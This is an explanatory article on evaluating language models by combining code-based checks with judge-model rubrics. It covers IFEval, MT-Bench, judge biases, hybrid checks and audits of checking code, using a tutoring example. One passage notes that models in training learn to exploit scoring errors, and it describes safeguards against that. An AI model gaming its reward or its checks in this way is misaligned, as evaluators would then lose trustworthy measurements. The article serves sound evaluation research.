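# Combining Rule-Based Metrics with Judge-Scored Rubrics in the Evaluation of Language Models

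## What code can measure and what a judge model can

To evaluate a language model, someone gives it a set of prompts and scores its responses. Some prompts make this easy. If the prompt asks for the capital of Wisconsin, a program can score the response by comparing it with the word "Madison". But most of what people want from these models, such as explanations and summaries, can be worded well in many ways, and no list of correct strings will cover them all. People can score such responses, but that is slow and expensive, so evaluators now leave much of the scoring to two automatic procedures, often used together.

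A rule-based measure is a score that a fixed program computes, so the same text always gets the same result. A judge is a language model that an evaluator asks to score another model's response. It normally works from a rubric, a written list of criteria with their scales that a person could also apply. Each criterion is one requirement or quality on which the evaluation scores a response. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, calls the two methods code-based and model-based graders, and says that evaluations of agents (models that act over many steps with tools) typically combine both with some human grading.

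A small suite that tests a tutoring model might ask it to explain to a beginner why the sum of two odd numbers is even. The response must be at most 150 words, use the words "odd", "even" and "pair", and end with a question to the student. The people who built the suite also want the explanation to teach well. A program can check nearly all of these requirements, but not whether the explanation teaches well.

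### How a rule-based measure works

Rule-based measures count, match or parse. To check the word limit by counting, a program splits the text at the spaces and compares the number of pieces with 150. To check the keywords by matching, it searches the text for "pair" and returns true or false. Matching also gives a rough check of the closing requirement, since the program can confirm that the last character is a question mark but not that the question is useful to a student. Parsing means reading the text as a structure. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about building language models, gives the example of JSON, a common format for structured data. Two JSON objects can be equivalent even if their fields are in a different order, so a program should parse both and compare the fields rather than the characters.

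*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the best-known collection of such checks. IFEval is a benchmark (a fixed public set of test prompts with a scoring method) built around "verifiable instructions", which are simple enough for a deterministic program to decide whether a response has followed them. The paper lists 25 types of these instructions, including word counts, forbidden words, numbers of bullet points and fixed closing phrases. Each of the benchmark's 541 prompts contains at least one.

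Rule-based checks take almost no computation, give the same result every time, and are easy to debug because anyone can read the code and see why a response failed. Their typical error comes from matching the text too literally. Zhou and colleagues describe an email that must end with a set postscript about liking cake. If a model puts the postscript in bold, it has followed the prompt, but the asterisks that mark bold type break the string match and the program records a failure.

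Zhou and colleagues therefore added a second, "loose" score. The program makes eight versions of each response by keeping or removing the bold marks, the first line and the last line, and passes the response if any version passes. The postscript now passes, but a 160-word answer can also pass a 150-word limit if removing its first line makes it short enough. For GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, the share of prompts with every instruction followed was 76.9% under the strict score and 79.3% under the loose one. The difference is small, but Zhou and colleagues concede that very few instructions are verifiable in every case. A program that scores a certain kind of response wrongly will do so every time, so rerunning it doesn't help, but correcting the code once fixes all those cases.

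### How a judge works

A judge is a language model prompted with the original task, the response and the rubric. It returns a verdict, often with a short reason. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) uses a very simple version, in which two small open models each receive an instruction, a response and a rubric, and each return a single whole number from 0 to 100. The rubric covers correctness, instruction following, relevance and completeness, clarity and coherence, and writing constraints.

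*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source toolkit for rubric scoring, calls the judge separately for each criterion. The judge must return a verdict with a reason or report that it cannot assess the criterion. Separate calls reduce the risk that, for example, a fluent style raises the accuracy score. The reasons let a person audit the scores, but Rao and Callison-Burch warn that a model's stated reason is a rationalisation after the fact and no substitute for human review.

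Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had judge models score one response at a time, compare two responses and name the better one, and grade a response against a reference solution. In mathematics, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt, sometimes on problems it could solve when asked separately. It did so in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a solution it had worked out beforehand. The tutoring suite needs a score for each explanation, so its judge sees one at a time.

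Judges cost more than code, but a small suite is still inexpensive to score. Frohn (2026), in *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy*, priced the scoring of high-school students' mathematical explanations at Khan Academy, an online teaching organisation, with one criterion per call. A thousand calls cost between $0.27 and $6.12 at March 2026 list prices, depending on the model and how much it reasoned before answering. At the highest price, scoring 200 tutoring explanations on three judged criteria, with three repeats, would cost about eleven dollars. For a suite of that size, the price of the judge should probably not determine whether to use one, but the cost of paying people to check it might.

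Repeatability is a bigger difference. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls, so the same judge can return different verdicts on the same text. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to pick the better of two answers, 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the most common verdict for their question. One judge never changed its verdict on 8 of the questions and the other on 10, but on the least consistent question no verdict reached half of the 50 trials. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality and varied their order from trial to trial, so 13.6% probably overstates the random variation in an ordinary evaluation. Setting the temperature to zero made the verdicts more consistent, but some still changed between trials.

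Judge models seem to score more consistently when the criteria are narrow. Frohn's models scored yes-or-no criteria at full temperature, and their repeated scores still agreed with a kappa of 0.89 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Judge models typically err in a consistent direction. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues found that some judges favoured whichever answer came first and some favoured longer answers. When they padded 23 answers by repeating a list in other words, GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. Those figures are now out of date. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) put 21 judges through about 541,000 judgments and found almost no correlation between length and verdict (at most 0.011). They tested only one rubric for comparing pairs,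 however, and do not claim that the problem is solved in general. Several of the judges still favoured answers in one position.

Other errors depend on the criterion. When Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash score 100 chatbot conversations, its ratings of naturalness tracked the reference labels well, but it caught only 14% of the responses that the labels marked as too long. This is only weak evidence, because a language model generated both the conversations and the labels. Still, it is a reason not to rely on the judge to enforce the 150-word limit, even though the judge reads the answer anyway.

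### From MT-Bench and IFEval to mixed benchmarks

Both methods became standard through work from 2023. MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues released that June, consists of 80 two-turn questions with open-ended answers. With ties excluded, GPT-4 as judge agreed with human experts on 85% of votes, and the experts agreed with each other on 81%. With ties included, the figures for the first turn were 66% and 63%. This level of agreement did much to make judge models accepted. IFEval followed in November, and Zhou and colleagues gave the possible bias of judge models as a reason to rely on code.

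Both sets of results are out of date as measurements of current models. Norman and colleagues found that judges of very different strength now fall within a narrow band on MT-Bench, and that a harder benchmark spreads them more than four times as widely. Later benchmarks, including FollowBench and ComplexBench, used both code and judges. In *AGENTIF*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025) assigned each of about 8,400 constraints to code, a judge or a hybrid check. In a hybrid check, a judge might extract a document's abstract so that a program can count its words. Not all benchmarks combine the methods this way. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for models that also take images, describes an existing Chinese benchmark as relying mainly on judges with checklists, and offers code-based rules for Chinese and English instead.

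### Two meanings of "objective"

People tend to call rule-based measures objective and judged criteria subjective. "Objective" covers two properties here, and a measure can have either without the other.

A measure can be objective in the sense that it is reliable or in the sense that it is valid. Reliability is how far repeated or parallel measurements of the same response give the same result. Validity is how far the measure captures the quality that its users want it to capture. A word count is perfectly reliable, but its validity depends on what it is used to measure. It is valid, more or less by definition, as a measure of whether an explanation respects a 150-word limit. It may be no good as a measure of clarity, because a short explanation can be cryptic and a longer one clear.

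Two invented answers to the tutoring prompt show how far apart the two can drift. The first keeps every rule:

An odd number is a whole number that is not even. The sum of two odd numbers is always even. For example, 3 plus 5 is 8, and 7 plus 9 is 16.

The other uses buttons:

> If you line up 7 buttons in twos, you get three full rows and one button left over. That leftover makes 7 odd, since an even number would leave none. If you do the same with 5 buttons, you get two full rows and one button left over. When you push the two groups together, the two leftover buttons make another full row, so the total, 12, is even. The same happens with any two odd numbers, because each leaves exactly one button over. What do you think happens if you add three odd numbers?

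| | Rule-keeping answer | Buttons answer |
|---|---|---|
| Words (limit 150) | 76 | 112 |
| Contains "odd" and "even" | yes | yes |
| Contains "pair" | yes | no |
| Ends with a question mark | yes | yes |
| Instructional quality, 1 to 5 (invented scores) | 2 | 5 |

The rule-keeping answer defines "odd" as "not even" but never says what "even" means. It offers two examples as if they proved the general claim, and closes with a question that a lost student will say yes to out of politeness. The buttons answer gives a reason that covers every case and then makes the student use it, but it says "twos" and "partner" where the prompt asked for the word "pair". If the next lesson builds on that term, the omission matters and the program should report it. But the program's results can't show that an answer that passed more checks also taught better.

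Judges can fail in the same way, with high reliability and poor validity. A judge that always picked the answer shown first would be perfectly consistent, but its choices would not measure quality. Norman and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen 3 8B, that agreed with itself almost perfectly across repeated runs (0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect). They showed it every pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have chosen each position half the time, but the model chose one position in about 69% of the comparisons.

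A judge that scores one answer at a time cannot favour an answer for its position, but it can be too harsh or too lenient. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of judges that scored student essays, found them "precise about scores that are wrong in a judge-specific direction". On only one of four sets of essays were the best judge's scores closer to the human scores than two trained human raters' scores were to each other. Averaging over repeated runs reduces random variation in a judge's scores but does not remove this bias. Frohn similarly found that taking the majority of up to seven calls barely changed agreement with people, because the judge mostly repeated the same misreadings.

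A criterion that calls for interpretation can still yield reliable scores. Frohn had three trained people score 900 student conversations on criteria such as whether the student had expressed a particular mathematical idea. No program could judge that by matching words, yet the scorers agreed with each other at kappas between 0.66 and 0.91 across the seven criteria. Each criterion came with notes on interpretation and examples of complete and incomplete responses, which surely helped. "Good instructional quality" is vaguer than any of Frohn's criteria, and two teachers given only that phrase might well disagree about the buttons. That would be a reason to write the criterion better before dismissing it as a matter of taste.

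The confusion does practical harm when it determines what goes into an evaluation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government bodies, warns that deciding to automate scoring can lead evaluators to measure a proxy that a machine scores easily instead of the quality they cared about. The warning applies to judge models as well as to code, and the guidance recommends validating automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. In the tutoring suite, for example, someone could write twenty more perfectly repeatable keyword checks in an afternoon, and the rule-keeping answer would probably pass most of them.

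## Deciding which criteria go to code and which to a judge

Before writing checks or rubrics, evaluators have to split what people want from a response into separate criteria and decide whether code or a judge should score each one. Some choices are obvious, such as using code to check a word limit and a judge to assess whether a response explains an idea well. Many other criteria could go either way, and enough wrong choices can make a mixed evaluation less accurate than a judge alone.

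### Sorting one requirement at a time

The sorting takes four steps:

1. Split each compound requirement until every part could pass or fail on its own. "Use the words 'odd', 'even' and 'pair'" becomes three criteria.
2. Make vague quantities exact. A judge prompt in *UNSPECIFIC* (2026), a paper on how models follow instructions, accepts "about N words" only if the count is within 10 percent of N.
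3. Ask whether a program could settle the criterion from the text of the response alone. If it could, the criterion goes to code.
4. If it couldn't, ask whether a program could settle the criterion once a model had found the right part of the response. If so, use a hybrid check. Otherwise the criterion goes to a judge.

Qi and colleagues did this on a much larger scale in AGENTIF, where they call such requirements constraints. The benchmark has 707 instructions from 50 agent applications. The instructions average 1,723 words, so the team first split each one into blocks. GPT-4o then extracted the smallest separate constraints from each block, and people checked them.

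GPT-4o sorted the constraints one at a time, using a short set of rules. A constraint goes to code if the relevant text is directly accessible and simple logic can check it, as with length, presence or format. It goes to a hybrid check if a model must first extract a particular section. It goes to a judge if it needs open-ended or subjective understanding, as with tone, relevance or factual accuracy.

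A rule that the abstract must have at least 100 words needs a hybrid check, because a program can't easily find where an unlabeled abstract begins and ends.

A constraint on content can still go to code instead of a judge. Qi and colleagues class a required keyword as a "semantic" constraint because it concerns content, but they check it with code because a string search is enough.

The easiest mistake to make is in the third step, where people mean to ask whether a program could settle the criterion but instead ask whether it could compute something related. One way to catch this is to try to write a response that passes the check but fails the requirement. This is impossible for a 150-word limit, once it is clear what counts as a word. It is easy for "ends with a question that makes the student think" if the program only checks for a question mark, because "Does that make sense?" would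 pass.

### Requirements that apply only sometimes

Many requirements have the form "if X, do Y". Qi and colleagues put their share in real applications at about 43%. They use GPT-4o to split each one into a yes-or-no question about whether the condition holds and a plain requirement that applies if it does. The two parts can need different methods. A program can check both parts of "if the output exceeds 100 words, include the keyword 'paper'", but a judge has to check at least the first part of "if the student seems confused, give a second example".

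If the condition does not hold, Qi and colleagues leave the requirement out of that response's score. The alternative is to count it as passed. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on marketing emails and similar business texts. One of their rules was to avoid superlatives such as "best" unless a source supports them. Under their rubric, a text with no superlatives satisfies this rule.

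Scores can change a great deal depending on whether cases where a rule doesn't apply are left out or counted as passes. Suppose the tutoring suite required explanations to say what any letter such as *n* stands for. If 20 of 100 explanations use such a letter and 10 of those say what it means, the model scores 50% when the other 80 are left out and 90% when they count as passes. The 50% figure is the better guide to how the model handles letters, but it rests on only 20 cases, and a model that never used such letters would get no score. Anyone who reports this figure should therefore also give the number of cases.

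*The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) excluded conditional requirements of the form "if X, do Y", on the grounds that when Y is missing from a response, a judge cannot tell whether the model rightly did nothing because X was false or wrongly ignored the rule. A judge that sees only the response does have this problem, but when X is a fact about the input, the evaluator can look it up. For example, one excluded rule applied to employees whose record marked them as ready for promotion, and a program could have read that field.

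Conditions that need interpretation are harder. Qi and colleagues took conditional requirements that models had failed, removed the condition, and ran the models again. The models succeeded on more than 30% of them, which suggests that they had misjudged whether the condition held. A judge also has to decide whether the condition holds and can make the same mistake.

### What happens when a judge counts

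Shergadwala tested how stable judges are on requirements with a definite answer, such as word limits, and on more subjective ones. The test used two simulated human-resources applications, one that writes performance reviews and one for career vision statements (short texts about a worker's career goals). Each of four models wrote a text for each of 80 invented employees, which gave 320 texts. The same four models then judged every text 90 times at temperature zero.

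Each application had eight objective criteria, such as a word limit or an exact phrase, and seven subjective ones, such as a motivational tone. The judge answered yes or no for each criterion and gave a short justification. The rubric score was the share of criteria that received a yes.

| Application and criteria | Agreement between runs | AC1 | Kappa | Standard deviation of rubric score (percentage points) |
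|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance review, objective | 99.88% | 0.9976 | 0.9731 | 0.32 |
| Performance review, subjective | 99.98% | 0.9997 | 0.9723 | 0.03 |
| Career statement, objective | 99.30% | 0.9860 | 0.7919 | 1.42 |
| Career statement, subjective | 99.99% | 0.9998 | 0.9979 | 0.03 |

The judges hardly ever changed their verdicts, but did so more often on the objective criteria. For the career statements, the objective score varied nearly 50 times as much as the subjective one. The variation was still small, since changing one verdict out of eight moves the score by 12.5 points.

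The verdicts were least stable on whether the statement contained the worker's career goal word for word, where they agreed 97.61% of the time. The word limit did not cause the instability. A string search should check for the exact wording instead of a judge.

Kappa can be low even when verdicts almost always agree. On one criterion, whether the headline contained an active verb about the future, verdicts agreed 99.80% of the time but kappa was only 0.523. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is very high when nearly every verdict is "yes". If 99.8% of verdicts are "yes", two picked at random will agree about 99.6% of the time. An observed agreement of 99.8% is then only halfway from chance to perfect agreement, so kappa is about 0.5.

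Shergadwala therefore relied on AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and was 0.996 for this criterion. AC1 is a reasonable measure of repeatability. But if a judge passes almost every text, an evaluator can't learn from either statistic whether the judge would notice a failure.

The judge's justifications were much less stable than its verdicts. For the word limits, Shergadwala extracted the word count that the judge cited in each run and measured how often the most common count for each text came up. It came up in about 19% of runs for the performance reviews, which had a 200-word limit, and in about 30% for the career statements, which had a 500-word limit. The verdicts on those limits agreed 99.57% and 99.99% of the time, respectively.

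The two results are compatible, since a judge might cite 185 words in one run and 192 in the next, and both are under 200. The verdicts were probably stable because few texts were close to the limit. A miscount of that size would not change the verdict on the 112-word buttons answer, but it could easily change the verdict on a 148-word answer.

The judges were more consistent when the evidence was a distinct item in the text. When they checked that a review contained at least two of the employee's project examples, the most common justification came up in 96% of runs. On the subjective criteria the figure ranged from 35% to 83%, but some of the variation in justifications is probably only paraphrase, because the clustering program used a threshold strict enough to separate "155" from "156".

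One result supports the first step of the sorting. The smallest judge's agreement fell to 88.6% on a two-part criterion, which required the first sentence to contain both the employee's name and the review period.

Shergadwala measured how stable the judges' verdicts were but did not compare them with correct answers. The judges were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Llama 3.1 405B and a small DeepSeek model, all of which are now old.

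### How much accuracy code adds

Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, measured accuracy. Their neuro-symbolic system, NSVIF, combines language models with formal logic. A model breaks an instruction into constraints and labels each one as logic or semantic. It writes a Python program for each logic constraint, a judge prompt for each semantic one, and a formula for combining the constraints, such as "A and (B or C)". A solver, a program that checks whether a formula holds, then combines the results into one verdict.

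Su and colleagues tested NSVIF on 820 responses with known answers. They scored each checker with F1, which is high only if most of the responses it passes are good and it passes most of the good ones. GPT-4.1 scored 69.1% as a plain judge and 94.8% inside NSVIF. The plain judge wrongly passed 347 responses, compared with 23 for NSVIF. They noticed that GPT-4.1 tended to estimate word counts instead of counting.

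They also ran a version that judged each constraint separately and used the solver but had no code for individual constraints. It scored 84.0%. Splitting the constraints and using the solver therefore added about 15 points together, and code added about 11 more. The experiment did not measure the effects of splitting and the solver separately. When every requirement must hold, a solver adds nothing to a plain "and", so most evaluations probably don't need one. A solver is more useful when an instruction contains alternatives or nested conditions.

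The gain would be smaller in an evaluation that mostly measures quality. Eight of the ten constraint types in this benchmark were logic constraints. The other two, topic and tone, were semantic, and Su and colleagues chose them because people rarely disagree about them.

The result reversed with a weaker model. GPT-4o-mini scored 66.6% as a plain judge and only 37.3% inside NSVIF, mainly because it sorted constraints badly. It found all the constraints in 734 of the 820 instructions but put at least one in the wrong category in 508. For example, it treated a text's topic as a logic constraint and wrote a program that only checked whether the word "education" appeared. A stronger model would make fewer of these mistakes, but a person should still review the sorting, as Qi and colleagues did for every constraint. This takes a few minutes for a suite with a dozen criteria.

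All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer judges may count better. Some judges can also run code. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a case in which two judges had to count the Os in each of two responses. The judge with a code tool wrote a short program, which returned 58 and 60. The judge without one counted two Os in "MY DEAR FRIEND", which has none.

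That is a single illustration and gives no error rate, but a current model with a code tool should be able to count words accurately. Even so, there is little reason to use one for this, because it would write the same few lines of code for every response and the evaluator would pay each time.

It makes more sense to have a model write the program once. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026), a model writes grading programs once per topic, and the programs then label every document at little cost and give the same labels on every run. They grade whether a document is relevant to the topic, a criterion that the four steps would send to a judge. An evaluator who uses this method first needs to check the programs' labels against human labels.

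### What the program tests in a hybrid check

People who write rubrics for training also need to sort criteria this way, because a model in training learns to exploit scoring errors. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, tag each criterion as verifiable or fuzzy. For a verifiable criterion, a model extracts a value from the response, such as a time or an option letter, and a program compares it with the known answer. For a fuzzy one, a judge gives no, half or full credit. About 61% of the criteria in their judge model's training data were verifiable.

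A useful rule for hybrid checks is that the program should test "a value extracted from the response, not a judgment produced by the extractor". Suppose a model reads the response, decides that it correctly describes a man in a red hat to the left of a bicycle, and returns "true". A program can confirm that the value is "true", but the model judged whether the description was correct, so the criterion belongs with the judged ones.

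Yu and colleagues also hide the correct answer from the extracting model, so that it can't copy that answer when the response doesn't contain it. They tested this on 250 responses that worked through a problem without giving a final answer. Their system wrongly gave credit in 11.5% of cases. The rate rose to 15.7% when the model was given the correct answer and other material normally hidden from it, and to 15.1% when the model scored the criterion itself instead of the program. On ordinary responses the three versions were almost equally accurate, at about 95%, so testing only ordinary responses would have missed the difference.

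Extraction can go wrong even without a visible answer. In the 23 cases that NSVIF wrongly passed, GPT-4.1 had altered the response while sending it to the checking program, and the altered version met the requirement. Qi and colleagues instruct the extracting model to copy text word for word and to return "None" if it finds nothing. A program can enforce word-for-word copying by searching the response for the extracted text and rejecting anything that isn't there.

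The same search can help with judged criteria. The judge prompt in *UNSPECIFIC* requires an exact quotation from the response as proof of every "yes". A program can confirm that the judge didn't make up the quotation, though it can't tell whether the quotation proves the point.

### Requirements that could go either way

The criterion "mentions the key idea" can refer to a word or to a meaning. In the tutoring example, the key idea is that the two leftover ones make a pair. The rule-keeping answer uses the word "pair" but doesn't express this idea, while the buttons answer explains it without using the word. Answers should have both, so the suite uses two separate criteria, with a program checking for the word and a judge checking for the idea.

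"Concise" can mean short or without wasted words. Someone who has to fit the answer on a phone screen wants a length limit, which code can check. For a teacher who wants no wasted words, length is a poor guide, because a 60-word answer can repeat itself and a 140-word answer may need every sentence. A judge might instead check whether any sentence could be deleted without losing a step of the explanation.

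"In active voice" is difficult for another reason. Nearly every sentence is clearly either in active voice or not, which is presumably why Shergadwala listed it among the objective criteria, but simple text matching can't determine which. A program that looks for a form of "to be" followed by a word ending in "-ed" will wrongly flag "the student is tired" and miss the passive "the buttons were put in twos". Shergadwala ultimately recommends a judge for this criterion.

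A grammar parser would identify passive sentences better than text matching, if someone tested it on sentences with known answers. Without a tested parser, the judge can quote each passive sentence it finds and a program can count the quotations. The count depends on how accurately the judge identifies passive sentences, so the criterion is still judged under the rule for hybrid checks. The evaluator also has to decide how many passive sentences are too many.

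A countable measure may capture only part of criteria like these. Purpura and colleagues wanted texts accessible to a broad audience, and measured this with the Flesch Reading Ease score, which depends only on words per sentence and syllables per word. They also wanted sentences of varied length and structure with "a compelling rhythm", and measured the standard deviation of sentence length.

Reversing the order of the sentences changes neither the readability score nor the rhythm score. The reversed buttons answer would open with the question about three odd numbers and end by lining up 7 buttons in twos, and no beginner could follow it.

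A proxy can also penalise good writing. For nearly all the models Purpura and colleagues tested, responses that used the required keywords tended to miss the readability target, with correlations of around −0.3 for two models. In a lesson on fractions, an explanation that used "denominator" wherever it was needed would likewise lose points for readability.

Judges make mistakes on such qualities too. On the criteria that Purpura and colleagues gave to a judge, its agreement with two human experts was 0.82 and 0.83, compared with 0.94 between the experts. A countable proxy may still be useful as a warning sign that is easy to compute, but it should be named for what it counts. A check on the standard deviation of sentence length, for example, should be called "sentence length varies" rather than "good rhythm".

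### The tutoring suite, sorted

Code can easily check the word limit and the three keywords. The requirement to end with a question to the student has two parts, so code checks for the question mark and a judge assesses whether the question is useful.

The weaknesses of the rule-keeping answer suggest replacing "instructional quality" with three narrower yes-or-no criteria: whether the explanation gives a reason that covers every case, whether it defines "odd" and "even" in terms a beginner knows, and whether its closing question makes the student use the explanation. Other teachers might choose different criteria, and an evaluator would have to compare the judge's verdicts with teachers' own ratings to find out whether these three capture good teaching.

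The prompt also implicitly requires correct arithmetic, which suits a hybrid check. The rule-keeping answer writes its sums out ("7 plus 9 is 16"), so a program alone could find them, but the buttons answer spreads 7, 5 and 12 over several sentences. A model can extract the numbers from each example, and a program can confirm that they appear in the response, that the first two are odd and that they add up to the third.

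| Criterion | Scored by | Rule-keeping answer | Buttons answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has at most 150 words | code | yes | yes |
| Contains "odd" | code | yes | yes |
| Contains "even" | code | yes | yes |
| Contains "pair" | code | yes | no |
| Ends with a question mark | code | yes | yes |
| Every worked example adds two odd numbers correctly | hybrid check | yes | yes |
| Gives a reason that covers any two odd numbers | judge | no | yes |
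| Says what "odd" and "even" mean in terms a beginner knows | judge | no | yes |
| Closing question makes the student use the explanation | judge | no | yes |

The verdicts in the last three rows are invented, like the earlier scores of 2 and 5 for instructional quality, but they are easier to check. A teacher who disagrees with a "no" on the second judged criterion can look for the sentence that explains "even", but would have little specific to check when disagreeing with a 2.

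## Writing and testing the rule-based measures

Code scores five of the nine criteria in the tutoring suite and part of a sixth. Its verdicts are repeatable but can still be wrong. For example, a program that searches for the letters "even" will also find them in "seven" and "eleven", so an explanation about seven buttons would pass without using the word "even". Most errors like this come from small choices the person writing the check didn't realise they were making.

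### Keyword checks

The program can avoid the "seven" error by matching whole words only. But a whole-word search for "pair" misses "pairs" and "paired", which most teachers would accept. A short list of accepted forms solves this. Whether the list should also include synonyms such as "twos" depends on why the keyword is required. If the next lesson builds on the term "pair", "twos" shouldn't count.

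A list of word forms can't capture meaning. "Even if you're unsure, have a guess" contains the whole word "even" in the wrong sense, and "you don't need to think about pairs" contains the keyword but tells the student to ignore the idea. Bonás, Malaquias Junior and colleagues (2026) openly accept this limitation in *CAPITU*, a benchmark for Brazilian Portuguese. One instruction asks for at least three words ending in *-inho* or *-inha*, which usually mark a diminutive. The check accepts any word with the right ending, so *caminho* ("path") counts. This is fine if the evaluator reports the result as a measure of word endings, not of diminutives.

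Checks for forbidden words tend to pass responses that should fail. A program can only find the clichés on its list, so a response with an unlisted cliché passes. Bonás and colleagues left out "avoid clichés" for this reason.

### Length checks

Suppose the tutoring model also writes hints of at most 25 words, and produces this one:

> 3 + 5 = 8. Each number has one left over, and the two leftovers make a pair. Does 7 + 9 work the same way?

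A program that splits the text at spaces counts 26 words, because it treats each plus or equals sign as a word. A program that counts unbroken runs of letters and digits gets 23. Both methods are reasonable, but the hint fails with the first and passes with the second. If the model had written "3+5=8" and "7+9" without spaces, the first program would have counted only 20. The second program, oddly, counts "don't" as two words.

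Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, stated in the prompt that a word is anything between spaces, so "state-of-the-art" and "don't" each count as one. The tutoring suite could use the same definition but ignore pieces with no letter or digit, which would give 23 words for the hint above.

A character limit makes more sense than a word limit if the text has to fit a box on a screen. A limit in tokens, the chunks of text that language models read and write, is useful for controlling cost. But different models split text differently, so a token limit is a poor way to compare two tutoring models.

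The check must also specify which text it covers. *VerIF* (2025) uses a model to turn instructions into separate checks, and its prompt requires the model to state whether a 300-word limit applies to the whole text or one section. Whoever writes the check also has to decide whether headings, lists and code blocks count toward the limit.

*When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) asked models for eight-word answers in several ways, such as "exactly eight words" and "do not use more or fewer than eight words". Compliance changed with the wording, although the checking program stayed the same. Anyone comparing two models should therefore word the instruction the same way for both.

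### Format checks

A strict format check accepts only the exact form, while a tolerant one first removes differences that don't matter. This choice can greatly affect how many answers pass. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of automatic checkers used to train models. It describes an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers scored the same set of answers, all rewritten in mathematically equivalent forms, and accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them.

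Tolerance can cause errors too. The same audit found a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more, presumably because it allowed a small relative error. Such an error might be acceptable in a measurement, but a count should be exact.

How strict a check should be depends on who or what will use the response. If another program has to read a JSON object, the check should reject anything that program can't read. If a student will read an explanation on a screen that turns asterisks into bold type, a check that the explanation ends with a question mark should ignore any asterisks after the question mark.

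### What audits of checking code have found

Vasileva's benchmark gives models up to 12 requirements at once and checks all of them with code. For an early version with 30 types of check, Vasileva audited all 55,962 reported failures and found discrepancies in 5,733 of them, or about 10%. These were the five most common causes:

| Cause | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Notes about the task | An essay avoids the letter "j", but a note at the end mentions the letter "j" | 3,721 |
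| Markdown formatting | The program reads the "#" before a heading as the first character of the sentence | 892 |
| Code blocks | The program splits code at its full stops and counts eight sentences instead of five | 503 |
| Numbered lists | The program treats the full stop after "1" as the end of a sentence | 379 |
| Puzzles with several solutions | The program accepts only one of the correct answers | 234 |

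Three smaller classes account for the rest. The eight counts add up to more than 5,733, so some failures apparently belong to more than one class.

The largest class, failures caused by notes, is debatable. The instruction banned the letter "anywhere", and a user would see the note, so a strict reader could call these real failures. Notes also affect some models much more than others, and they caused 78% of GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on the forbidden-letter check.

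Vasileva's solution was to have models put the final answer between tags and to score only the tagged text. This worked for most of the 15 models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro used the tags in only 47% of its responses. When the tags were missing, the program scored the whole response, including any reasoning before the answer, which introduced a new error for models that often left out the tags.

Vasileva also compared 25,000 verdicts with those of reimplemented checks and found 99.98% agreement, excluding verdicts with a known discrepancy. This is good evidence that the code follows its specification, but not that the specification is right. For example, two programs can make the same mistake if both use the same poor definition of a sentence.

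A later spot check, on a version with 36 types of check, revealed more. Claude Opus 4.6 re-examined small samples of failures that had come close to passing, and Vasileva reviewed every discrepancy it flagged. On requirements about the order or length of sentences, 33% to 59% of the sampled near misses were false failures, because the program had treated tables and lists as prose. On one type of logic puzzle, a parsing error had caused 1,051 false failures. Correcting it would raise DeepSeek V4 Pro's pass rate on those puzzles from 15% to 59%. Before the final analysis, Vasileva fixed three of the four problems that the spot check had found.

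Some of the responses that passed had problems too. One requirement asked for a set number of code blocks, and 82.4% of the responses that met it contained empty blocks.

For *CCTU*, a benchmark of tool use under constraints, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the checking code. Graduate students then reviewed it until two in a row found no problems. They revised the code for 27% of the 200 test cases. One check for Markdown formatting required a heading, a list and emphasised text all at once, and the reviewers changed it to accept any one of them. A check for JSON format also counted words, although a separate check already covered length, so a response that was too long would have lost credit twice.

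Sometimes no response can pass a rule-based check, and *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) found such cases in IFEval. One prompt required the "#" character at least four times, but the checking function only handled the letters a to z. Another required the model to repeat a sentence containing commas without using any commas.

### Testing the tutoring checks

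Before running a check on real responses, its author should write some short texts with known answers, mostly ones that only just pass or only just fail. Programmers call these unit tests. For the tutoring suite they might include:

| Check | Should pass | Should fail |
|---|---|---|
| At most 150 words | A text of exactly 150 words | A text of 151 words |
| Contains "even" | "Even numbers leave none over." | "Take seven buttons." |
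| Contains "pair" | "The leftovers make pairs." | "Repair the sum." |
| Ends with a question mark | A question in bold, with asterisks after the question mark | A question followed by "Good luck!" |

An empty response is also worth testing, because it passes every length limit and every ban on a word. Finally, someone should write one complete response that passes all the checks, to confirm that they are compatible.

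Unit tests only cover problems that the author thought of, so a person should then read real responses and compare their own verdicts with the program's. They should sample passes and failures separately. If 95% of responses pass, a random sample of 100 will contain only about five failures, which is too few to learn much about false failures.

Gupta and Joshi define two error rates. The false-pass rate (their "false positive" rate) is the share of bad responses that the program passes. The false-fail rate is the share of good responses that it fails. An audit doesn't give these rates directly, because the auditor samples by the program's verdict, not by whether the response is actually good.

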